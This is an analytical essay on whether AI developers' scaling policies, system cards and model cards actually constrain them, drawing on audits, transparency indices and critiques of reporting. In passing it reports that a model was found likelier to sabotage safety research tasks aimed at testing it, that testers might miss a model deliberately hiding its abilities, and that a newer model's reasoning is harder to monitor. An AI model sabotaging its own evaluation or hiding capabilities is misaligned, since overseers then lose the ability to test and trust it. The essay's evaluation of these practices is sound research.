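In 2023 METR, under its earlier name of ARC Evals, proposed what were then called responsible scaling policies. According to *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, such a policy states what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. Campos (2023), in *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, compared this with ISO 31000, the general international standard for managing risk. In ordinary risk management, an organisation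 first sets a risk tolerance, which is how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk, and reduces it until it is within the tolerance. American regulators, for example, require reactor designs to have an estimated core damage frequency of no more than once in 10,000 years.

The scaling policies named worrying capabilities without giving a figure for acceptable risk. ARC Evals had suggested a threshold at which a model could make most people with a life-sciences degree as effective at developing a biological weapon as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10% of them. Nobody can answer that without first deciding how many deaths, at what probability, are acceptable. Anthropic's policy called it "unlikely" that a model at one of its danger levels could survive on its own in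 the outside world. Campos objected that this might mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and that after an accident nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or been very unlucky.

Campos also attacked what he called the white knight clause, which lets a developer continue past its own limits if it believes that less careful rivals are a greater danger. He wrote that every company thinks it is one of the good ones. Anthropic had included only a weak version of the clause, but it has since dropped its pledge to pause. Campos wanted companies to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state that they were no basis for law.

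The argument about tolerances is strong, but the numbers would be hard to produce. Campos acknowledged that engineers understand how reactors fail much better than anyone understands how language models fail. He replied that nuclear engineers in the 1970s had also started with very little data and had become more careful by making estimates anyway. The first estimates for AI would be rough. When Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's next danger level would cause human extinction, their answers ranged from above 1% to 5%. A company could publish a reassuring number as easily as a reassuring test result, so Campos wanted an independent body to choose the people making the estimates.

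Defenders of the policies conceded some of the critics' points. One complained in the comments that Campos had spent nearly the whole post showing that the policies were insufficient, which the defender already accepted. The defender thought the real question was whether putting weak policies into law would make stronger laws easier to pass later. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) called good scaling policies a necessary first step and complained that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy of their own. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the idea of scaling policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that even preliminary policies create urgency and make a pause more likely, but that voluntary policies can't replace regulation.

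Akash Wasil, another critic, feared that policymakers would hear a different message, which Wasil paraphrased as "Let us keep scaling, and trust us to figure it out over time". Both sides wanted regulation but disagreed about whether a voluntary policy would bring it closer or replace it.

Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has also defended the company's later thresholds. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic's policy clearly specifies the next danger level, that the company tested Claude Opus 4 against it before release, and that the system card gives the details. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the thresholds don't exist, but it doesn't address Stein-Perlman's complaint that readers can't follow how Anthropic gets from its test results to a verdict.

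A reader of *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* offered a better defence of high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can do very well on them and still be of limited use to an attacker. But the reader could not see why, in that case, Anthropic had treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

### Legitimacy and staff

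Some safety critics object to AI companies' safety work as a whole, not just the documents. Contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum have argued since early 2023 that this work helps the companies build dangerous systems faster. In their view, a respected safety team attracts worried engineers who might otherwise have stayed away, and people who would have campaigned for a moratorium assume that the team is handling the problem.

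This could well happen, but nobody making the argument had counted the engineers or the campaigners, and it is hard to know what they would have done otherwise. Hubinger answers that Anthropic's founders set it up with the explicitly altruistic aim of making AI go well. That explains their motives, but the objection is about effects, and a sincere founder might attract more talent than a cynical one.

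Outside evaluators also had reason to worry about lending legitimacy. METR, the best known of them, largely agreed with the critics that these tests do not amount to control. After some people described it as having audited leading models, it published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct them. METR wrote that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude had not provided meaningful oversight. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, with too little access for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision. When METR later tested o3, OpenAI's system card reported that tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances, and that METR might not have detected a model deliberately hiding its abilities.

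### The two charges compared

The ethics critics and the safety critics both object that companies assess themselves and that a bad result need not have any consequences. Goodman and Tréhu complain that companies are measured against their own goals. Their complaint applies to the o3 report, except that OpenAI had not stated its goal precisely enough for anyone to measure whether it had been met.

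Widder and Campos disagree, though, about how much companies should quantify. Widder worried that companies turn ethical questions into scores and stop listening to people's experience. Campos thinks companies calculate too little and wants them to publish a probability of mass death.

Critics also disagree about which harms matter most, so one group's priority can look like safety-washing to the other. One safety writer considered it a sign of safety-washing when companies say "safety" but mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful. A commenter replied that anyone who wants AI to be harmless in the future should make it harmless now.

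The remedies differ too, and for many safety critics the obvious one is a halt. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told 80,000 Hours in June 2025 that she would expect most of the world to reject even a 1% risk of destroying civilisation to get AI's benefits sooner. The commenter who feared that models would merely seem safer thought that only a threshold forcing a nearly complete stop would help, and only if companies could not game it.

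The ethics critics mostly want affected people to have a say over particular uses of AI, including the power to refuse them. Halting the training of more powerful models would do little for tenants a screening program rejects, because that program already exists and doesn't need a more powerful model. Banning tenant screening would not help prevent a pandemic either.

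## The case that publication does constrain companies

A system card could limit what a company does later even if the company wrote it purely for its reputation, so defenders of such documents don't have to show that companies publish them for good reasons. Outsiders might use what a company publishes as evidence against it. Staff who know they will have to report on a model might look for faults and fix them before release. Rivals might feel pressed to match a company with better testing or safeguards. Legislators might turn a voluntary document into a legal requirement.

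| Mechanism | What we would expect to see if it works | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence for outsiders | Companies fix a fault sooner when outsiders have named them than when they haven't | Companies improve at the same rate either way |
| Duty to report | Staff find faults while preparing a report and fix them before launch | Staff write the report after the launch decision, and nothing else changes |
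| Pressure on rivals | Companies adopt a competitor's safeguard soon after it appears, without a government asking | Companies copy the document but not the safeguard |
| Template for law | Laws borrow from the documents and demand more than companies already do | Laws demand only what companies already do, or legislators drop a bill because the documents exist |

### Gender Shades and the re-test

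The best evidence that published findings change products comes from outside researchers' work on face analysis. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products, from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii (the maker of Face++), that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The existing test sets were of little use for comparing groups, because 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in another had lighter skin. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set of parliamentarians' faces, balanced by gender and skin type. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but no higher than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

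*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports results as of August 2018, on the same faces, for the three products Gender Shades had tested and for two it had not, from Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in Gender Shades had released new versions within seven months of that audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Since none had started above 34.7%, each was now at roughly 17% or lower, compared with 31.37% for Amazon and 22.50% for Kairos. Overall error fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points at the named companies, while Amazon's stood at 8.66% and Kairos's at 6.60%.

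Amazon and Kairos could have read Gender Shades, but knowing about the problem and having a published way to measure it apparently did not make them catch up by August. This suggests being named mattered. *Saving Face* (2020) later found something similar. After Amazon too had faced a public audit, it released an updated product, and gender classification became the task with the smallest differences between groups in its results.

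The comparison covers only five companies, and the audited ones were not chosen at random. The named companies may have planned their updates anyway, and Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving. The repairs may have been narrow too. *Saving Face* warns that audits may encourage companies to improve only on the tasks that outsiders publicly test.

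Even so, this is much better evidence for outside audits than for model cards. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the question, built the test and published the companies' names, and Raji and Buolamwini later repeated the measurements. A company filling in its own card could have used one of the older test sets and truthfully reported a high score. Face analysis was also easy to audit, because the products were on the market and the researchers needed little more than suitable photographs. Outsiders repeating OpenAI's biology tests on the "helpful-only" o3 would have needed a version that OpenAI did not sell.

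Outside findings have had other effects too. Buolamwini (2019) cited both audits in testimony to a US House of Representatives committee. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that independent researchers and Twitter's own team both confirmed that Twitter's image-cropping tool favoured white faces, and that Twitter stopped using it for most image previews.

Critics can also use a company's own documents to challenge it. Stein-Perlman could dispute OpenAI's verdict on o3 in detail because OpenAI had published the scores. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, used Anthropic's earlier commitments to ask whether the company had broken promises when it revised them in 2026. Companies sometimes revise a card soon after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and expanded the limitations section six days later to warn that observing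 no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. That correction is useful, whoever prompted it, but it is a smaller result than fixing the product.

### What a published commitment does inside a company

Holden Karnofsky has given the fullest defence of the idea that public commitments change how staff work. He set out his argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), after helping METR develop scaling policies in 2023 and before joining Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Under an if-then commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must delay its release or further development until certain safeguards are in place.

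Karnofsky's main example is a model that could talk someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. The commitment applies if the model would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then release the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model so that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain it. A developer that can't do this should not keep the model. This commitment is more exact than the thresholds Campos criticised, although Karnofsky left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

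He thought people who disagree about when AI will become dangerous could accept the same commitment. Those who expect the danger soon would expect safeguards soon, while sceptics would expect to pay for little more than testing. Test designers would also know what to measure, and a company would have a reason to hire security staff before it needed them. If companies could release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they might start competing to build better safeguards.

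Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he wanted governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves. He also considered if-then commitments a poor fit for harms that build up through many smaller incidents, which would include much of what the ethics critics worry about.

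In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (February 2026), Karnofsky says he believes Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than it would have without something like its policy. He thinks researchers prioritized building filters largely because of the policy, but he gives at least as much weight to how it helped staff coordinate. Engineers had to fit the filters into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked harmless questions, rule on customers' requests for exemptions, and make sure partner platforms ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a public goal that the leadership supported.

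When Anthropic turned on these safeguards in May 2025, it wrote a report for its board and the public explaining why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky worked on the report and found that gathering everything in one place made the biggest weaknesses much clearer. Since then, when colleagues have considered changing the filters or exempting a customer, someone has often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

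Defenders of publication would predict this kind of effect. But the account comes from Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who led the rewriting of the policy, and nobody can check what the company would have done without a policy. He is more believable because he reports doubts as well as successes. He is unsure that the work on filters was worth all the effort, and he worries that the policy drew attention to a few prominent security measures at the expense of dull, general ones.

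### Rivals and legislators

Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged a "race to the top". Within a few months of the policy's publication in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks, and some companies later introduced similar filters against biological weapons. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted such frameworks (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

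The timing is consistent with rivalry, but some companies may also have been responding to governments, since sixteen had announced by September 2024 that they would have frameworks ready for an international summit in France. The filters are better evidence than the frameworks because filters cost money and annoy customers, while a company can easily copy the outline of a framework. The face-analysis results suggest that pressure from rivals can be weak, since Amazon and Kairos had not matched their improved competitors by the re-test.

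Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its commitments. Williams and Freund fear that others will use Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause as an excuse to weaken theirs. But they welcome Anthropic's new promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable.

Such pressure requires somebody to compare the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the research centre Simula, compares Anthropic's card with four of its earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google, and assesses how transparent and verifiable they are. Karnofsky hopes that outsiders' comparisons will push companies to write better reports even when no policy forces them to. He adds that the amount of pressure depends on how much people care about the risks.

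California, New York and the European Union have all drawn on company frameworks in their laws. Karnofsky had hoped that voluntary practices would become a floor for regulation if political will was strong, and thought they might be the best available option if it was weak. By 2026 he had concluded that policymakers find it much easier to require what companies already do, because they care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry. He did not think governments had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. Voluntary documents may therefore help legislators bring careless companies up to the level of careful ones without requiring much more of the careful ones.

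### Bietti's warning

Some critics would dismiss this evidence without weighing it. Bietti traces such "ethics bashing" to at least three misunderstandings. Critics see companies using ethics as a communications strategy and conclude that it is nothing more. They assume people must choose between philosophy and political representation and organising. And they dismiss moral philosophy as academic talk about problems that need practical solutions.

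Bietti describes ethics as a form of inquiry that helps people judge between competing policies and does not favour self-regulation or any other arrangement. By that account, someone who argues that a voluntary model card is worse than a ban is also doing ethics. *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (Harcourt, 2026) makes the related point that people can come to use criticism of AI to obscure their own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

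Bietti's argument offers companies only limited support, because Bietti agrees that ethics-washing is on the rise and is defending moral philosophy, not model cards. It gives critics a reason to examine each document before condemning it, but it provides no evidence that any document has restrained a company.

### Constraint or selective candour

The companies' own claims for system cards are more modest than the strongest defence of them. On its *Deployment safety* page, OpenAI presents them as a way to share its technical work to make its systems safe, including how deployed models perform in evaluations and what risks it measures. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would use the findings to inform the release of future models and their safeguards.

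Anthropic also wrote there that it had decided against making the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. It instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. This is good evidence that what a company learns about a model can change a release, but weaker evidence that publication can, because Anthropic might have made the same choice if it had never planned to publish a card. The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra.

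One objection to this defence is that a company chooses what to disclose, and may choose only what does it no harm. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of its own policy, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. One was that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. Admitting to such a short delay does a company little harm and makes it look scrupulous. Anthropic's new policy then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which the company said would avoid rushed work. But the list also included a more serious admission, that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Stein-Perlman later made much the same complaint about several companies.

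Even alarming disclosures can help a company. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that some observers saw Anthropic's emphasis on the safety of its Mythos models as an effort to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. If customers read an admission that a model is dangerous as proof that it is powerful, the admission is weak evidence of candour.

Stronger evidence comes from companies that keep reporting a measure after the results get worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol, a result any company would be glad to publish. But OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. According to Fast Company Middle East, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was natural for more capable models to explain less of their work in plain language, and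 that the company needed new ways to make them more verbose. This disclosure is hard to explain as advertising. By contrast, Anthropic left its warning about easy biology tests out of the Claude Sonnet 4 report.

Companies could provide better evidence by listing their planned tests before running them, so that readers could see which results were missing from the card. When outsiders find a serious fault after a release, an investigator with access to company records could check whether staff already knew about it. To show that publication itself changes conduct, researchers would need comparisons like Raji and Buolamwini's, perhaps between similar models that a company released with and without a public report. Internal messages showing that staff fixed a fault because they would otherwise have had to disclose it would be even stronger evidence.

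Karnofsky's experience suggests that constraining a company can make it harder for the company to be candid. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to slow down or pause. He felt enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He expects honesty to be easier in the new reports, because an unwelcome conclusion no longer carries such a heavy penalty. He is probably right, but a company that can report a danger without penalty is also freer to carry on despite it. If the penalty stays, someone other than the company should probably decide whether its model has crossed the threshold.

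## Whether outsiders can check what the documents say

Outsiders can use a system card as evidence against a company only if they can test its claims. To repeat the test in which the medicines assistant got 6 doses wrong in 100 questions, a researcher would need the questions, the tested version of the assistant, the number of attempts it had at each question and the rule for marking an answer wrong. Without these, the researcher has to trust the company's figure. Studies of real documents find that developers usually publish scores but leave out much of what a reader would need to check them.

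### Cards on Hugging Face

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) studied Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish AI models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, and 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keyword-searching software to work out which sections of the cards developers had filled in.

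| Section of the card | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model and seldom how well it worked. The software found actual results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections they had filled in. Those results were usually averages over a whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had invented the model card largely to get scores for separate groups. Few cards had an environmental section, and about 85% of those sections came from tools that build a model and write part of its card automatically. The share of cards with a section on limitations or evaluation was falling over time.

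Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards matter to users. A co-author at Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each card. The team measured how downloads changed from the three weeks before to the three weeks after, and compared this with the change for 92 similar models that got no new card. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. In the second batch, of 16 models, they rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group did not change significantly.

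The researchers suspect that Thanksgiving hid an effect in the first batch. That isn't very convincing, because they posted the second batch only a week later and its three weeks also included Thanksgiving. Even a clear rise would show only that a card attracts users, which a good advertisement would also do.

By January 2026, all but two of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card, and 376 had something specifically about safety (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Often this was a general warning that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how the developer had tested it or what had gone wrong. More popular models did not have fuller safety information. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues studied 7,902 projects on the site and found that developers who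 documented their evaluations were also more likely to document risks. But the 789 high performers from the site's largest competitive leaderboard did worse at this. Any extra downloads from a good card don't seem to have been enough to get the most successful developers to write about risk.

Hobbyists and students publish on Hugging Face alongside companies, so these figures mainly describe common practice across the field. The companies with the most powerful models publish much longer documents, but these may still lack the information a reader needs.

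### How the large companies score

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives AI companies a score out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average was 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

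Much of the drop from 58 may come from changes in the index rather than from companies becoming less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers rewrote the list of indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Fewer companies also helped with the scoring. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, and many disclosed new information. In 2025 only 30% agreed, and the researchers had to collect the initial information on six of the 13 companies themselves. That probably lowered some scores, although declining to answer questions about transparency also suggests that a company doesn't value it much.

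Some of the decline was real. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training, but it did not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, which seems too large a drop to attribute only to a change of criteria.

The index also covers the companies' test results. Wan and colleagues found that companies publish a wide range of evaluations but often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

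*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used three language models to grade the public documentation of 50 AI models, for less than $3 in total. For each topic on a list, the graders decided by majority whether the developer had covered it in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. xAI, which came joint last in the Stanford index, was among the leaders with about 80%. The two scorecards cover different ground, since the Atlas gives almost half its marks to safety topics, while the index also covers matters such as data, energy and how people use the models. But the gap is still a reason not to treat full coverage as openness, because a company could write in detail about every safety topic without publishing a single test that an outsider could repeat.

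### Tests for biological and chemical weapons

STREAM, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, is better suited to finding such gaps. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) that they had tried to keep their requirements practical for developers. A report gets one point for each item it satisfies and half a point for each item it partly satisfies.

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the checklist to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts assessed most of the tests independently and settled disagreements with a third, then sent their judgements to the companies for comment. All three analysts had helped write STREAM, which was published after the company reports.

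The three reports, among the most detailed of their time, varied a lot, even from test to test. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 items that applied to ProtocolQA, its test of fixing errors in laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions. Anthropic's best-documented test satisfied 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's satisfied 5 of 19.

The same seven items were missing from all three reports, including an example question, a full account of how the company had elicited the model's abilities, and a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. Stein-Perlman had complained about this last omission a few months earlier. Anthropic published a threshold for each test but didn't explain how it would combine the results into an overall conclusion.

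The analysts also showed how a missing detail can change the meaning of a score. OpenAI had reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used a version where the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version where the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report, so OpenAI wasn't hiding anything. But few readers would have guessed that scores on the easier version could stay the same even though the model had improved.

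The human scores that Google DeepMind had left out mattered more. The analysts added expert scores from other publications and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of one test, so the comparison is not exact. Still, those scores would have made it harder for readers to accept that the model lacked dangerous capabilities.

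### Counting the claims that hold up

Two studies from 2026 checked whether a reader could find support for individual claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a set of standard tests run at Stanford. On a three-point scale, it rated 38.1% of the claims well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated and the rest in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

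Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, the second study, is smaller but focuses more on the large companies. Chaudhury tried to verify 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 developers, using only what the developers had released with the documents. Thirteen claims, about 21%, could be verified directly. The rest could not, mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders had no access to what they needed.

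Neither figure measures how many claims are false. A company may have run a careful test, reported the result it got and left the details out of an already long document. The percentages also depend on each researcher's own rating scale, and would have been different with a stricter or more generous one. But most claims fell short in both studies, even though the studies used different scales and examined different documents.

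Simula closely reviewed Anthropic's June 2026 model card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest results, because Anthropic had used internal software, unpublished methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable to customers. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Simula credited Anthropic with disclosing more than its competitors about comparisons with other models and about test questions that had leaked into the training data, although the company had stopped disclosing some details of the leaks.

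The reviewers were more critical of how the card presented its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The model had also become worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this in the card, but gave it little prominence under a reassuring headline. The reviewers called this the clearest case of the model being made to look better than the evidence supported, and saw a comparable pattern in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

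Simula's reviewers could make this criticism because Anthropic had published the figures, so the fault is different from hiding results. A patient reader could make the same criticism, but most officials and journalists won't read that far. Anthropic also corrected the card publicly, and two days after publication its *System Card* (2026) had a dated list of changes, including corrections to charts that had named the wrong model. That is better practice than editing a document without notice, as companies have sometimes done with their safety frameworks.

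Comparing companies is harder still. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) attempts to compare the models that four companies released in one week of September 2026. The companies often ran different tests, and even tests with the same name could differ in version, tools or settings.

A document can be useful even if few people can repeat its tests. In November 2026 OpenAI released software that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card detailing how it had evaluated the software. Online platforms had relied on a few such detectors whose makers published almost nothing about how well they worked. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), including Margaret Mitchell, who led the 2018 paper that proposed model cards, warmly welcomed the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries,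 so hardly any outsiders could rerun the tests. But a platform can now use the card to help it choose a detector and decide how far to trust it, which is the use Mitchell and colleagues had in mind in 2018. This is an easier case than a system card, because OpenAI was describing a tool for others to use and not justifying its own decision to release a powerful model.

### Late and missing cards

Outsiders sometimes had nothing to check because a company released a model before publishing its safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report, including safety tests, on every major public release more powerful than the best existing models. It had made similar promises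 to the G7 countries and at a summit in Seoul. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later it still hadn't appeared. Google had published test results by early June, when Stein-Perlman reviewed them.

The spokesperson's answer may well have been true, but it didn't explain the delay or why the company could finish the product before the report. Google also didn't answer when Fortune asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model. OpenAI had also published its card for Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports, weeks after launch.

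OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. If so, the White House promise did not apply, since it covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company decides which of its models the promise covers.

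OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking together in March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, said that OpenAI had released possibly the world's best model for some dangerous tasks without any public safety tests. The testers behind the post had noticed the gap by accident, after spending $6,000 testing an earlier Pro model instead of the cheaper version they meant to test.

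Commenters then told the authors that Pro was probably not a separate model. It seems to run the Thinking model several times and select the best answer, and OpenAI had released Pro versions without their own cards since at least o3-pro. The authors added a prominent correction. One commenter understood OpenAI's view to be that if the underlying model is safe to release, so is anything that only runs it repeatedly.

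That reasoning works if the model's safeguards hold however often someone asks. It is weaker if the company argues that the model lacks a dangerous ability, since extra attempts can raise the scores. OpenAI had run its biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5 for this reason, and because the model was already close to the High threshold. It may have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro, but it didn't publish any such results.

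### Security or convenience

Companies have some good reasons to leave things out. Ho and Berg acknowledged that a full account of the testing could help an attacker. And if a company publishes its test questions, later models may train on them, which would make the test worthless. At the Seoul summit, the companies reserved the right to withhold information if sharing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society. They also promised to share the withheld details with their home governments.

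Security is a less likely reason for an omission if a competitor published the same information. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for its virology scores but left out the human scores on the test, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no margins of error. It is hard to see how either detail would help anyone make a weapon. Security better explains what all three left out about elicitation. Some omissions may reflect neither caution nor self-interest, because the companies had not yet seen the checklist and may not have thought of those items.

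Even when security is a real concern, companies can often give outsiders some evidence about their testing. They could publish one example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study, and keep the rest of the test private. They could also show the sensitive details to an independent expert who publicly confirms that the testing was sound. STREAM gives credit for this. If a company does neither and just cites security, readers have to trust it without the evidence the document was supposed to provide.

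The same problem comes up with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. If they published all of it, rivals could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes five things that companies should disclose about the chain of thought, such as whether people can still read it and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

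Davies and Bearman checked what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to October 2026. All three had fully reported how much better a monitor does when it can read the model's reasoning as well as watch its actions. Their disclosures on the other four points were partial. The companies used different definitions and mostly private tests, so others can't easily repeat or compare the results. Davies and Bearman want companies to give the raw reasoning text to qualified outsiders, as several did when METR assessed their internal models in early 2026, but don't ask for it to be made public. That precedent suggests companies have options besides full publication and secrecy.

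### Audit cards and evaluation cards

Researchers have proposed two further documents to fill these gaps. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that anyone reporting an evaluation include an audit card stating who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and time they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed their work. A company could add the audit card to its system card as a section.

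To see how much of it was already available, they scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, from 0 to 2 on each point. The average score was 0.86. Most reports described the test itself reasonably well. Scores were much lower for access, which averaged 0.35, and for how testers were chosen and paid, which averaged 0.15 and was missing entirely from 17 of the 20 reports. Readers would want to know if the testers had only a few days, or if the company could decide whether to hire them again. Brundage and colleagues also note that system cards often mention outside testers only in general terms, and that by some analyses reporting on outside testing has got worse.

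An evaluation card would make the numbers easier to trace and compare. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that gathers published results automatically, so nobody has to fill in another form. Someone who reads that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH can look up which version and part of the benchmark was used and how the answers were marked. The site also flags missing settings and shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score.

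By June 2026 the site covered 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. For 96.5% of the scores, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the maximum answer length. Some of these settings may be in documents the site had not picked up. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% limit about half the time. Readers therefore have good reason to be cautious about a score that one company reports and nobody else has tested, even if the company was honest.

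Both cards would make a company's omissions more obvious, but neither would require it to run a good test. Staufer and colleagues scored only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed its work. A company that now omits an awkward detail from its system card could also omit it from an audit card.

### What would settle the dispute

The studies so far show that readers often can't check the claims. To find out how many claims are wrong, independent testers would have to go into the companies, draw a random sample of safety claims from recent system cards, and repeat the tests with the original questions, settings and model versions. If nearly all the results held up, the missing details would still inconvenience researchers but would be weak evidence of safety-washing. If many results did not hold up, and most of the errors had made the models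 look safer, critics would have much stronger evidence that the documents mislead.

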